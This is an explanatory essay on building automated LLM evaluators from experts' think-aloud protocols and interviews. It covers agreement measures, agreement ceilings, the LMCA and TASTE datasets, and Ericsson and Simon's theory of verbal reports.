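# Think-aloud protocols and cognitive task analysis as sources for automated AI evaluators

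## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

Think-aloud protocols and cognitive task analysis are methods for finding out how skilled people think. In a think-aloud study, a person says what she is thinking while she works. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer asks her what she noticed and how she decided. Researchers developed both methods to study people, but some developers of AI systems now use them to build automated evaluators, which are language models that grade essays, news reports or arguments in place of an expert. The approach is attractive because experts are slow, expensive and few. If an expert can explain how she grades, perhaps a machine can follow the explanation.

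### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that gives a score, label or ranking to a piece of work in place of a human evaluator. The usual term is "LLM-as-a-judge", and it covers a lot: *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) includes under it any use of LLMs to evaluate "objects, actions, or decisions" by rules, criteria or preferences. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

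$R = P_\theta(X, C)$

Here X is the work to evaluate, C is the context that comes with it (instructions, criteria, perhaps a few graded examples), P is the model with its learned parameters θ, and R is the result. The judge scores a single item, picks the better of two, or ranks three or more.

An expert's knowledge can enter this formula in different ways. Her reasons can go into C as written instructions. Her verdicts (the final scores, labels or preferences she gives, without the reasons for them) can go into C as graded examples or into θ through training. Building a judge from what experts say about their thinking assumes that the reasons will be useful to it.

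### Why experts are the bottleneck

A test suite shows whether a program behaves correctly, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof, but essays, legal opinions and philosophical arguments have no such check. Developers have long treated such tasks as "non-verifiable" because complete and accurate grading instructions are so hard to write, according to *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026). Somebody who knows the subject then has to read each piece, and this grader "has historically been the costly, unscalable part", according to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026).

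*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much expert time hand-rated data takes. The team collected critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and politics, and rated them by hand. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the team's announcement of an early release. The raters also spent seven to eight hours in meetings comparing notes on a test set of 52 critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques, and Emery Cooper had rated all but 16 of them (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). At ten minutes each, those ratings would have taken one specialist about 240 hours, for a dataset that is small by machine learning standards.

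Law schools have the same trouble. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade open-text legal answers, notes that grading is so slow that students get little feedback before the exam that counts. Experts also lose patience with grading. In the ethnography *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a team building a chatbot asked teaching specialists to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating with a justification. The work proved too tedious, so the developers stood in for the specialists, reasoning that by then they had a fair sense of how the specialists would apply the criteria.

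### The proposal

The proposal is to make the same substitution with an LLM, using better records of what the experts said. Researchers would record experts reasoning about pieces of work, extract the steps they go through, and write those steps as instructions. An LLM would then follow the instructions on work the experts have never seen.

The company Forum AI has built a full-scale version, described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). In several hundred hours of interviews, experts looked at AI outputs and explained their reactions. Goldfarb and colleagues report that experts from different professions followed much the same sequence. They decided what kind of answer the question called for, looked at how the answer handled the question's premises, checked for marks of quality specific to the field, and then weighed the answer as a whole. Staff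 wrote this sequence up as standards, a largely separate pool of raters applied the standards to produce graded examples, and engineers tuned LLM judges to reproduce the grades. For political neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that sorts prompts by type and sets rules for each type. Under these rules, an answer that argues one side counts as neutral if the user asked for one side. Goldfarb and colleagues find good agreement between the LLM judges and experts on new cases, but the figures come from the company that builds the judges and cover only news reporting.

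Smaller versions go back at least to 2024. Chu, Kim and Yi (2024), in *Think Together and Work Better*, had four people with backgrounds in journalism and English teaching think aloud over news summaries. They combined the remarks with similar output from LLMs to make a checklist of yes/no questions for an LLM judge. Their experts saw the summaries together with the scores, so they were describing what a rater should look for, which differs somewhat from voicing a judgment as it forms. Willison (2024), in *30th October 2024*, describes a method from Hamel Husain, a practitioner who writes about evaluating AI products. A domain expert answers yes or no to whether the AI achieved the desired outcome and writes a critique explaining each answer. The critiques then go into the LLM judge's prompt.

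### Protocols, interviews, rubrics and pipelines

A think-aloud protocol is the transcript of a person saying her thoughts while doing a task. Chu and colleagues trace the method to the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in 1980. In a concurrent report, the person talks during the task, as students do while solving problems in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026). In a retrospective report, she recalls her thoughts after finishing.

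Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, decisions and strategies behind skilled work. The interviewer takes a more active part than in a think-aloud session, typically by going through a particular case and asking what the expert noticed, what she compared it with and what would have changed her mind. These methods aim to uncover tacit knowledge, which a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. Goldfarb and colleagues adapted their interviews from the psychologist Gary Klein's work in this tradition.

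A criterion is a single stated test of quality, and a rubric is a written set of such tests with instructions for scoring. Nagl calls a rubric analytic when it breaks the expected answer into criteria that each carry points or levels, and instance-specific when it was written for one task. Rubrics vary widely in how precisely they define their scores. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reproduce one for short stories in which a 3 out of 5 for complexity means that the story "has some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas". The rubric of Cooper and colleagues runs to several pages and has seven dimensions, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the argument depends on the claims under attack. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims, and a strength of 0.5 means that a reader who fully believed the claims would be half as confident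 in them after reading the critique.

A judge pipeline is an LLM judge divided into separate steps whose results are combined into one verdict. The simplest way to divide it is by criterion, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes as letting the model assess each aspect independently. In a common set-up, according to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model takes one criterion per call, writes a critique and then answers yes or no. A combination rule then turns the answers into a verdict. (*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, says developers should report a "scoring function" along with the models and prompts.) Chu and colleagues count the yeses. Goldfarb and colleagues put each cited source into one of six categories, flag state-controlled outlets, and feed both results into a formula that their experts wrote.

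### One rating, spoken aloud

Suppose a researcher called Ruth talks as she reads an argument and an objection to it, and rates the objection's strength on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument is that popular schools should allocate places by lottery because a lottery treats every child equally. The objection is that a lottery doesn't treat children equally, because rich families who lose the draw can pay for a private school and poor families can't.

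> "OK, so it's going after 'treats every child equally'. That's pretty much the whole argument, so if this lands it's serious. Does it land? The draw itself does treat them the same. It's what happens afterwards that isn't equal. And that's true of any way of handing out places, isn't it, rich families always have a way out. So it's not really about lotteries. There's something in it, though. Point four. No, point three."

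A developer with this transcript could write a short pipeline for an LLM to run. The LLM would find the claim under attack, then score how much the argument depends on that claim (centrality, in the terms of Cooper and colleagues) and how far the objection refutes it (strength). It would check whether the same complaint would apply to every alternative, and mark the objection down if so. It would then combine the results into a number between 0 and 1 and repeat these steps for the next thousand objections.

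### Five premises

The case for building a judge this way rests on five premises.

1. Experts' reports reflect the thoughts that produce their verdicts. Ruth talks about lotteries and rich families, but perhaps the objection simply read to her like chatbot prose and she had marked it down before she reached the second sentence. The possibility is a live one. Cooper and colleagues hide the source of each critique from their raters because it could sway the ratings, and they admit that a rater can often tell when an LLM wrote the text anyway.

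2. The reports, with good follow-up questions, contain enough of those thoughts. Nothing in the transcript explains why 0.4 became 0.3. An interviewer could ask, and Ruth might know or might not. *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, a framework published by Amazon, puts part of the difficulty down to knowledge that experts pick up through experience and struggle to articulate. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) goes further and treats some loss as unavoidable: it leaves out reactions such as "this sentence doesn't read right" on the ground that nobody can turn them into reusable reasoning.

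3. An LLM applies a written criterion as the expert who stated it would. By "any way of handing out places" Ruth meant the ways a real city might try, and an LLM could take the words to include abolishing private schools. Cooper and colleagues have a real example of such a gap. One of their arguments claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", using the premises that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the belief premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the strength of this critique between 0 and 0.1, presumably because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9.

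4. A combination rule can turn the results of the steps into the expert's verdict. In the rubric of Cooper and colleagues, the overall rating starts from strength multiplied by centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors, with no formula for the adjustment. For a critique of approval voting (a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like), Emery Cooper gave 0.5 for centrality and 0.67 for strength. The product is 0.34 and her overall rating was 0.35. Caspar Oesterheld's scores of 0.33 and 0.63 multiply to 0.21, and his overall rating was 0.29. Multiplication almost reproduces one expert here and misses the other by a fair margin.

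5. The result beats what a developer could get from the verdicts alone. The rival is a verdict-only model, fitted to an expert's past ratings without any of her reasons. *Through the Judge's Eyes* explains why such models are tempting: few datasets record the reasoning behind a label, because writing it down takes raters much longer than giving the label. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a verdict-only model trained on the ratings from Cooper's team. On critiques kept out of training, it closed about half the gap between a mid-sized open model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Goldfarb and colleagues do compare their judge with AI-written rubrics and win easily, but the agents that wrote those rubrics saw no expert labels. The comparison is good evidence that expert input helps. It cannot separate the experts' reasons from their verdicts.

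These premises can fail independently. Ruth's report could be accurate and complete while the LLM misreads "alternative". The LLM could apply every criterion as she would, but the pipeline could still combine the results in a way she never does. Even if all of this works, a few hundred old ratings might, in some fields, have done the same job for less money. A false premise can also be harmless. If Ruth makes up her reasons after the fact but does so consistently, steps based on them may still predict her ratings. Agreement between the pipeline's verdicts and the expert's is therefore weak evidence that her report was true, and disagreement doesn't show which premise is false.

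### Matching the expert and being right

How much each premise matters depends on what the judge is for, and people who build judges tend to run three aims together.

One aim is for the judge to match the expert's verdicts. If Ruth says 0.3, the judge should output 0.3, or close enough given how much experts differ among themselves. Cooper and colleagues score models this way. On their dataset, a score of 100 would mean the model replicated the human ratings perfectly, but they expect even an ideal judge to get about 85 because those ratings are noisy.

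Another aim is to match the reasoning, so that the judge arrives at 0.3 for Ruth's reasons. Nagl finds that the two aims conflict in law. Researchers in language processing treat an automatic grader as a predictor of the human grade and check it by measuring agreement. In examination law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer and needs a justification, because the student may contest it. Nagl agrees with the legal view. A judge can match verdicts for bad reasons. In the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak and long critiques written by the team are almost always strong, so the team suspects that a judge could score well just by recognizing who wrote each critique.

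The last aim is to be right about the work, and Ruth herself may be wrong about it. The lottery objection, for example, may deserve much more than 0.3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the dataset's scores, says the dataset covers subjects where the final answer is often contested but people can still judge single arguments. Expert ratings are therefore a sensible stand-in for the truth, though not a guarantee of it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own panels and leave open whether equally qualified experts would have set different targets.

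If premise 1 fails, a judge can still match verdicts, as the case of consistent made-up reasons shows, but it can't match the reasoning. Even if all five premises hold, the judge won't necessarily be right, because a perfect copy of Ruth repeats Ruth's mistakes. The aims can also conflict. Raters on Cooper's team sometimes change a rating when a colleague points out something they overlooked. If a judge noticed the same thing first, a test against the original rating would count the judge's rating as an error.

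## What counts as reproducing an expert's verdict

Suppose Ruth and an LLM judge each rate the same hundred objections. They will seldom give an objection exactly the same rating, so whoever built the judge needs a measure of how far apart the ratings are, and some idea of what a perfect judge would score on it.

### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the expert and the judge give the same label. Say an examiner and a judge each mark 200 essays as pass or fail, and each passes 180 of them:

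| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner passes | 165 | 15 |
| Examiner fails | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 essays, or 85%. But two markers who each passed 90% of the essays at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 for the joint passes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the joint fails). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance:

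$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.17$

The table shows that kappa is so low because the judge failed only 5 of the 20 essays that the examiner failed. A judge that passed every essay would have had higher raw agreement (90%) but a kappa of zero.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of strong and weak essays. If the examiner and the judge had each passed half the essays, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.7, so kappas from different sets of essays are hard to compare. Basic kappa also treats scoring a 5 as a 4 as no better than scoring it as a 1. Weighted kappa fixes this by penalizing larger disagreements more, usually by the square of the difference between the scores.

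For scores on a scale, like Ruth's, two common choices are rank correlation and mean absolute error. Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the works. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two raters' scores. The two measures can favor different judges. Suppose Ruth gives four objections 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and one judge gives them 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. This judge matches Ruth's order exactly, but its mean absolute error is 0.33 because it scores every objection too high. A second judge that gives every objection 0.3 doesn't distinguish good objections from bad ones, but its mean absolute error is only 0.2.

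This happens with real models. When Cooper and colleagues tried squared error on the models of 2025, only a few frontier models did better than a rule that gave every critique the dataset's average, a bit over 0.3. Squared error also rewards hedging. In their example the human ratings are all 0 or 1 and the model is right 80% of the time. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1, its mean squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, though it knows nothing more than before. (Its mean absolute error rises from 0.20 to 0.30.)

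Converting a scale to pass or fail adds another arbitrary choice, which is where to put the cutoff. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared an expert's ratings with crowdworkers' ratings on a seven-point scale for how accepted a message would make someone feel. They used F1, a common accuracy score for labels that runs up to 100. The same ratings gave an F1 anywhere from 45 to 95, depending on the cutoff.

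### The agreement ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, and one expert's verdict on the same work can change from week to week. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement any judge could be expected to reach given this inconsistency.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology and education, gives a way to estimate it. It treats a rating X as a true score T plus an error E. T is what the experts' ratings have in common, and E is everything else, such as a misread sentence or a tired afternoon. Take two experts whose errors are equally large and unrelated to each other or to T. The correlation between their ratings is then the share of the variance in each expert's ratings that comes from T:

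$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$

This is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The correlation between T and one expert's ratings is the square root of that share, $\sqrt{r}$. If the two experts' ratings correlate at 0.7, a judge whose scores matched T exactly would correlate with either expert at $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84. No judge could be expected to do better, because the rest of Ruth's rating is her error, which nothing in the work predicts.

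So the ceiling is higher than the agreement between experts. A judge that correlates with Ruth at 0.75 agrees with her better than an equally good colleague does and can still improve. Averaging several experts cancels some of their errors and raises the ceiling further, to about 0.91 for two such experts and 0.95 for four.

Real experts can break each of these assumptions. If Ruth and her colleague both mark down anything that reads like chatbot prose, their shared habit counts as part of T, so T can differ from the true quality of the work. If Ruth is always hard on arguments about fairness and her colleague isn't, the formula treats her habit as error, but a judge trained on her ratings could learn it and exceed 0.84. If the colleague is simply careless, his ratings account for most of the low correlation, and the ceiling on a judge's correlation with Ruth is higher than the formula gives.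 The choice of works also matters, because including many hopeless objections makes any two experts appear to agree more.

### LMCA

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the dataset from Cooper's team, contains 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 expert ratings in total. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that gave every critique exactly half the experts' rating would therefore score 100. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) instead reports results on 747 LMCA critiques as a weighted absolute error against a single reference rater, where lower is better, so its results aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

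There are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so more than half the critiques must have only one rating. For those, the "average of the experts" is one person's rating, nearly always Emery Cooper's. Under the simple model above, the team's ceiling of about 85 would fit experts whose ratings correlate with one another at roughly 0.72.

Some of the noise behind the ceiling comes from experts applying their own standards imperfectly. On the test set of 52 critiques that several people rated, Emery Cooper's first ratings were on average 0.123 away from the panel's final average, measured by weighted absolute error across the rubric's dimensions. She then rechecked most of them, with access to LLM ratings but before seeing her colleagues' ratings, and the distance fell to 0.077. She thought the rechecking helped far more than the LLMs did. Both distances are slightly too small because the panel's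 average includes her own final ratings. Still, a judge tested against her first ratings would have a noticeably lower ceiling than one tested against her checked ratings.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues publish to track how well models reason where no test or proof can settle the answer. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent and a multiple-choice test on decision theory. Neither involves matching expert ratings, so a model could in principle score close to 100 on both, which puts the ceiling of the whole index at about 91. On August 10, 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the team loosely expected models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

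### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring those for each question. They first scored alone and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

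Baig and colleagues then counted how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair:

| Preferences counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Chance is 50%, so before discussion these researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Neither discussion nor confidence alone helped much, but the combination did, presumably because confidence means more when a researcher still has it after hearing a colleague's objections. Pooling two opinions doesn't fully explain the gain, since averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%. The 68% is based on about 60 comparisons, though, and could easily be several points off.

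To build the benchmark, the team kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. That left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal from the outside researchers' scores and checked which was higher. Human agreement estimated this way was 77%. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

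The full set of ratings records what researchers think of a stack of proposals, including all the near-ties. The TASTE benchmark selects from these ratings, so it records only what one confident researcher clearly preferred after talking it over. A single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and on 16 pairs most of the outside comparisons went against the label. Leaving out the near-ties is a sensible way to build a test, since there's little point in grading a model on them, but it means a good score wouldn't show that a judge could handle close calls.

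None of the 19 models the team tested has scored well yet. Claude Fable 5 came first with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5, which leads the Conceptual Reasoning Index, got 51%. Skill at rating philosophical critiques evidently doesn't carry over automatically to research proposals.

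The 77% estimates how often another researcher would agree with the expert, and a perfect judge could beat it. Suppose each pair has one answer that researchers tend to choose, and that any two researchers choose it independently and equally often. To agree with each other 77% of the time, each would have to choose it about 87% of the time. A judge that always chose it would therefore agree with either researcher about 87% of the time.

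### When experts disagree for good reasons

Baig and colleagues had an LLM sort 129 of the discussions behind TASTE by the main cause of disagreement. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or the text had confused both researchers. Talking can resolve most of these disagreements. In another 44%, the researchers expected different results from a technique, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Two competent people can discuss such points fully and still disagree.

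Kumar and colleagues studied a field where disagreement is just as natural. Three experts in communication read 200 text conversations in which one person shares a trouble and another offers support. They rated the conversations on 21 questions from four frameworks, three from earlier papers and one that Kumar's team introduced. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. It was high on questions that are fairly easy to answer from the text, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or asked questions. It was much lower on whether the supporter showed an understanding of the other person's feelings, because an expert has to guess what somebody meant and how it would come across. On one such question, two of the three expert pairs had kappas below 0.3.

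An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, which Kumar and colleagues describe as near-expert reliability. The comparison favors the LLM because they compared the experts with one another in pairs but compared the LLM with the median of all three, which is a less noisy target. By a rough calculation that treats the median as an average, a fourth expert as good as the others would have scored about 0.67 against it. The LLM also did badly on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, a question where mistakes could hurt people. Its kappa was 0.17, while the experts' kappas with one another were between 0.35 and 0.51.

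### Whose verdict

If good experts disagree, the developer has to decide whose verdict the judge should reproduce. Using one expert's verdicts keeps them matched to the reasons she gave. Ruth's transcript describes how she got to 0.3, and there's no particular reason to expect steps taken from it to produce anyone else's rating. But her ratings also include all of her slips and quirks.

Taking the median or average of several experts' ratings reduces noise, but it can produce a verdict that none of them holds. One position in LMCA compares choosing a deaf embryo in IVF with deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Cooper and colleagues describe two defensible ways to rate this critique. A rater can judge the view on its face, where it seems fairly compelling, or can also consider the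 well-known arguments against it. If one expert gave 0.7 using the first approach and another gave 0.2 using the second, the average would be 0.45, which neither expert's reasoning supports.

A panel's verdict after discussion is probably the best guide to the quality of the work. On the 52 test critiques, the raters' final scores differed from the panel average by no more than 0.07 on average, compared with as much as 0.13 for their first scores. The raters were told not to change their scores merely because others disagreed, so the convergence should mostly reflect points that somebody had missed. A recording of Ruth working alone won't contain the colleague's remark that changed her mind, so anyone building a judge from think-aloud protocols would have to record the discussion as well.

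Keeping every expert's original ratings is useful whichever target the developer picks, because nobody can work out the ceiling or change the target later from averages alone. Cooper's team keeps the original ratings even when a rater revises them, but not every dataset preserves individual ratings. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets in which people rate arguments, examines 24 that keep each rater's labels separate.

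### A minimum test

A claim that a judge reproduces an expert's verdicts has to be tested on held-out cases, which the developer didn't use to write the steps, choose the examples or tune the combination rule. Related cases have to be held out together or not at all. If four critiques attack the same argument and three went into building the judge, the fourth isn't really new. Many of the pairs in Baig and colleagues' data share a proposal, so when they showed models examples of past ratings, they divided the data by research question instead of by pair.

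The verdicts on those cases should come from the same experts whose reasons were used to build the judge. If the steps come from Ruth and the test ratings from somebody else, a poor result could mean that the steps are wrong or just that the two people disagree.

A second expert should then rate the same cases without seeing Ruth's ratings, so that the developer can compare the judge's agreement with Ruth to the second expert's, using the same measure. Cooper and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 on 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated. Measured against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld's weighted error was 0.139, and that of GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.208. These cases were enough to tell the two apart, but detecting smaller differences takes more. For a percentage like the ones in TASTE, cutting the margin of error from ten points to five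 takes about 400 pairs.

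## Thinking aloud and the first programs written from it

The first two premises of the proposal are that the expert's report has to reflect the thoughts behind her verdict and has to contain enough of them. The standard defense of such reports is in Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) and their later book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised in 1993). Many psychologists at the time dismissed anything people said about their own thinking as introspection. Ericsson and Simon replied that the same psychologists relied on speech in every experiment where a participant called out an answer. They proposed treating spoken thoughts, like eye movements or reaction times, as data that a theory of thinking has to explain, without assuming that the speaker describes her own mind correctly.

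### What a person can report

Their theory distinguishes two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items. Long-term memory holds everything else she knows, but she must bring an item into short-term memory before she can talk about it. A person who thinks aloud can therefore report only what passes through short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon illustrate this with mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head keeps track of intermediate results, such as the 3 she carries and the 315 she gets from 7 times 45, before she reaches 765. She can report all of these. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no intermediate results to report.

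According to Ericsson and Simon, a person can recognize a familiar pattern in a tenth of a second or less, and the intermediate stages never reach short-term memory. Similarly, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task as they practice it. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but hides its intermediate results. They expect a good protocol to show steps that take a second or two, and to have gaps wherever the speaker has become very quick.

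Ruth, the researcher who rated the lottery objection, remarks that its complaint is "true of any way of handing out places". She may have worked this out on the spot, or she may have quickly recognized a flaw she had seen in a hundred other objections. The transcript shows that she had the thought either way. But if she recognized the flaw, the transcript won't show what in the text gave it away, which a developer would very much want to know.

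### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon sort spoken reports by how much work the speaker has to do before she can say anything:

- **Level 1:** She says words that are already in her mind, such as the numbers in a sum.
- **Level 2:** She puts something non-verbal into words, such as a mental picture of a chessboard.
- **Level 3:** She has to select or produce something extra. Ericsson and Simon give the example of drivers who must report every traffic hazard they notice and nothing else. Giving reasons for one's behavior also belongs here.

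Saying a thought aloud takes almost no effort if it is already in words. Putting a mental image into words takes some time and effort, so the speaker may slow down, and she may leave things out when the task gets hard. Ericsson and Simon expect her to think the same thoughts in the same order as she would in silence, because neither kind of speaking makes her attend to anything she would otherwise ignore.

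Explaining is different because the speaker often has to look for the explanation. Suppose a researcher interrupts Ruth at "point four" and asks why. She might go back to the objection, notice that some cities have hardly any private schools, and change her number to 0.2. She wouldn't have had that thought if nobody had asked. She also learns from the question what the researcher cares about, and may read the next objection with that in mind.

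Most of the judge-building projects described so far collect explanations, whether in Hamel Husain's written critiques, Forum AI's interviews or the remarks of Chu and colleagues' experts on what a rater should look for. These explanations are Level 3, so the evidence that thinking aloud doesn't change a person's thinking doesn't cover them. They can still be useful, but a developer who asks Ruth to justify her ratings should test the judge against the ratings she gave while explaining them, because her silent ratings may come from somewhat different thinking.

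### Running a think-aloud study

The usual procedure follows from the theory. The researcher neutrally asks the participant to say whatever goes through her mind, without asking for reasons. The participant practices on an easy task until talking feels natural. When she goes quiet, the researcher reminds her to keep talking without commenting on the content. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), for example, ten students solved chemistry problems with tutoring software, and a researcher prompted anyone who was silent for more than five seconds.

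Next comes transcription, which speech recognition software now does well enough for many studies. The researcher then divides the transcript into segments, each short enough to hold about one idea, and gives each segment a code from a fixed list. Part of Ruth's transcript might look like this:

| What Ruth says | Code |
|---|---|
| "it's going after 'treats every child equally'" | Finds the claim under attack |
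| "That's pretty much the whole argument" | Judges centrality |
| "The draw itself does treat them the same" | Defends the claim |
| "that's true of any way of handing out places" | Tries the complaint on the alternatives |
| "There's something in it, though" | Grants the objection some force |
| "Point four. No, point three." | Sets a rating, then lowers it |

Some of these codes are debatable. "There's something in it, though" could be a new consideration in the objection's favor or just a summary of what Ruth has already said. A pipeline written from the first reading would have an extra step. So a second person normally codes some of the transcripts independently, and the researchers report how well the two sets of codes agree, often with kappa.

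### Talking during the task or after it

A concurrent report can slow the task down and may be hard to give when the task involves talking or listening. A retrospective report avoids both problems but depends on memory. Ericsson and Simon think it works best right after a short task, when some of the thoughts are still in short-term memory and the rest are easy to retrieve. Retrospective reports get worse after many similar tasks in a row, because the person mixes them up. If Ruth rates fifty objections in an afternoon and then tries to recall what she thought about the twelfth, she may well describe the fifteenth.

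The wording of the question matters as much as the timing. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways a researcher could learn that someone used a particular subgoal (an intermediate result she aimed for on the way to the solution). The researcher could ask "Did you use X as a subgoal?" and get a yes. The researcher could ask whether she used any subgoals, and she could name X. Or she could mention, unprompted, that she was trying to get X first. The three reports are logically equivalent, but the unprompted remark is by far the best evidence, because anyone can say yes to a direct question without remembering anything.

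General questions are riskier still. A person asked "How did you do these tasks?" may generalize from a few cases she remembers, or redo a case in her head and describe that. She may also answer from what she knows about how such tasks should be done, which may have little to do with what she did. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 finding that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behavior. They argue that the experimenters had asked about things the participants never attended to.

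When building a judge, it is safer to ask Ruth what she thought about this objection, just after she has rated it, than to ask "How do you rate objections?" Her answer to the general question might seem to be the instructions the LLM needs, but she knows the official rubric and could recite it sincerely whether or not she follows it. The developer should do the generalizing instead. Ericsson and Simon point to an older example of good practice, the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan proposed in 1954 and in which interviewers always ask about specific events. In one of Flanagan's examples, interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall an occasion when they had felt disoriented and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

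### Does talking change the thinking?

Reactivity is the change that speaking aloud makes to the thinking it is meant to record. Researchers test for it by giving the same tasks to people who think aloud and people who work in silence. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (r = −0.03), but people asked to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

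Ericsson and Simon predicted this pattern thirty years earlier, and Ericsson was one of the people who checked it. But an average near zero can hide effects in particular tasks. Some researchers have found that talking makes people worse at recognizing faces and at solving puzzles that require sudden insight. Ruth's first impression of a piece of writing might be more like recognizing a face than doing a sum.

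The comparison also relies on tasks with right answers, so that the researcher can count mistakes, but an expert's rating of an argument has no answer key. A developer can instead have several experts rate the same objections, some while thinking aloud and some in silence, and swap the groups for a second batch. If the ratings given aloud are systematically higher or lower than the silent ones, or agree less with them than the silent ratings agree with one another, talking has changed the ratings. This test would take little time compared with several hundred hours of interviews.

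### Six hundred people making 24

Until recently, think-aloud studies were small because coding the transcripts takes so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of the work. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. Wurgaft and colleagues believe this is the largest think-aloud experiment to date.

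Each player got two practice problems and then ten real ones, with up to three minutes for each. Software detected whether players were speaking and asked quiet ones every 20 seconds to talk more. After each problem, players rated how fully they had voiced their thoughts, and anyone who gave 3 or less out of 5 got another reminder. The team still had to discard 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings, or about 19%, because they contained nothing relevant to the game. They also dropped 213 others, mostly from people who had already had at least half of their recordings discarded, which left 4,947 recordings from 541 people.

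The team represented each recording as a graph of the player's search. With the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 8, for example, a player who says "five minus four is one" moves from the state {2, 4, 5, 8} to {1, 2, 8}. "One plus two is three" leads to {3, 8}, and three eights make 24. A player could also work backward by saying "three eights would do it, so can I make a three?", which becomes a subgoal in the graph. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and an LLM wrote code that built the graphs. A checking program looked for errors such as bad arithmetic and sent the code back for correction up to five times.

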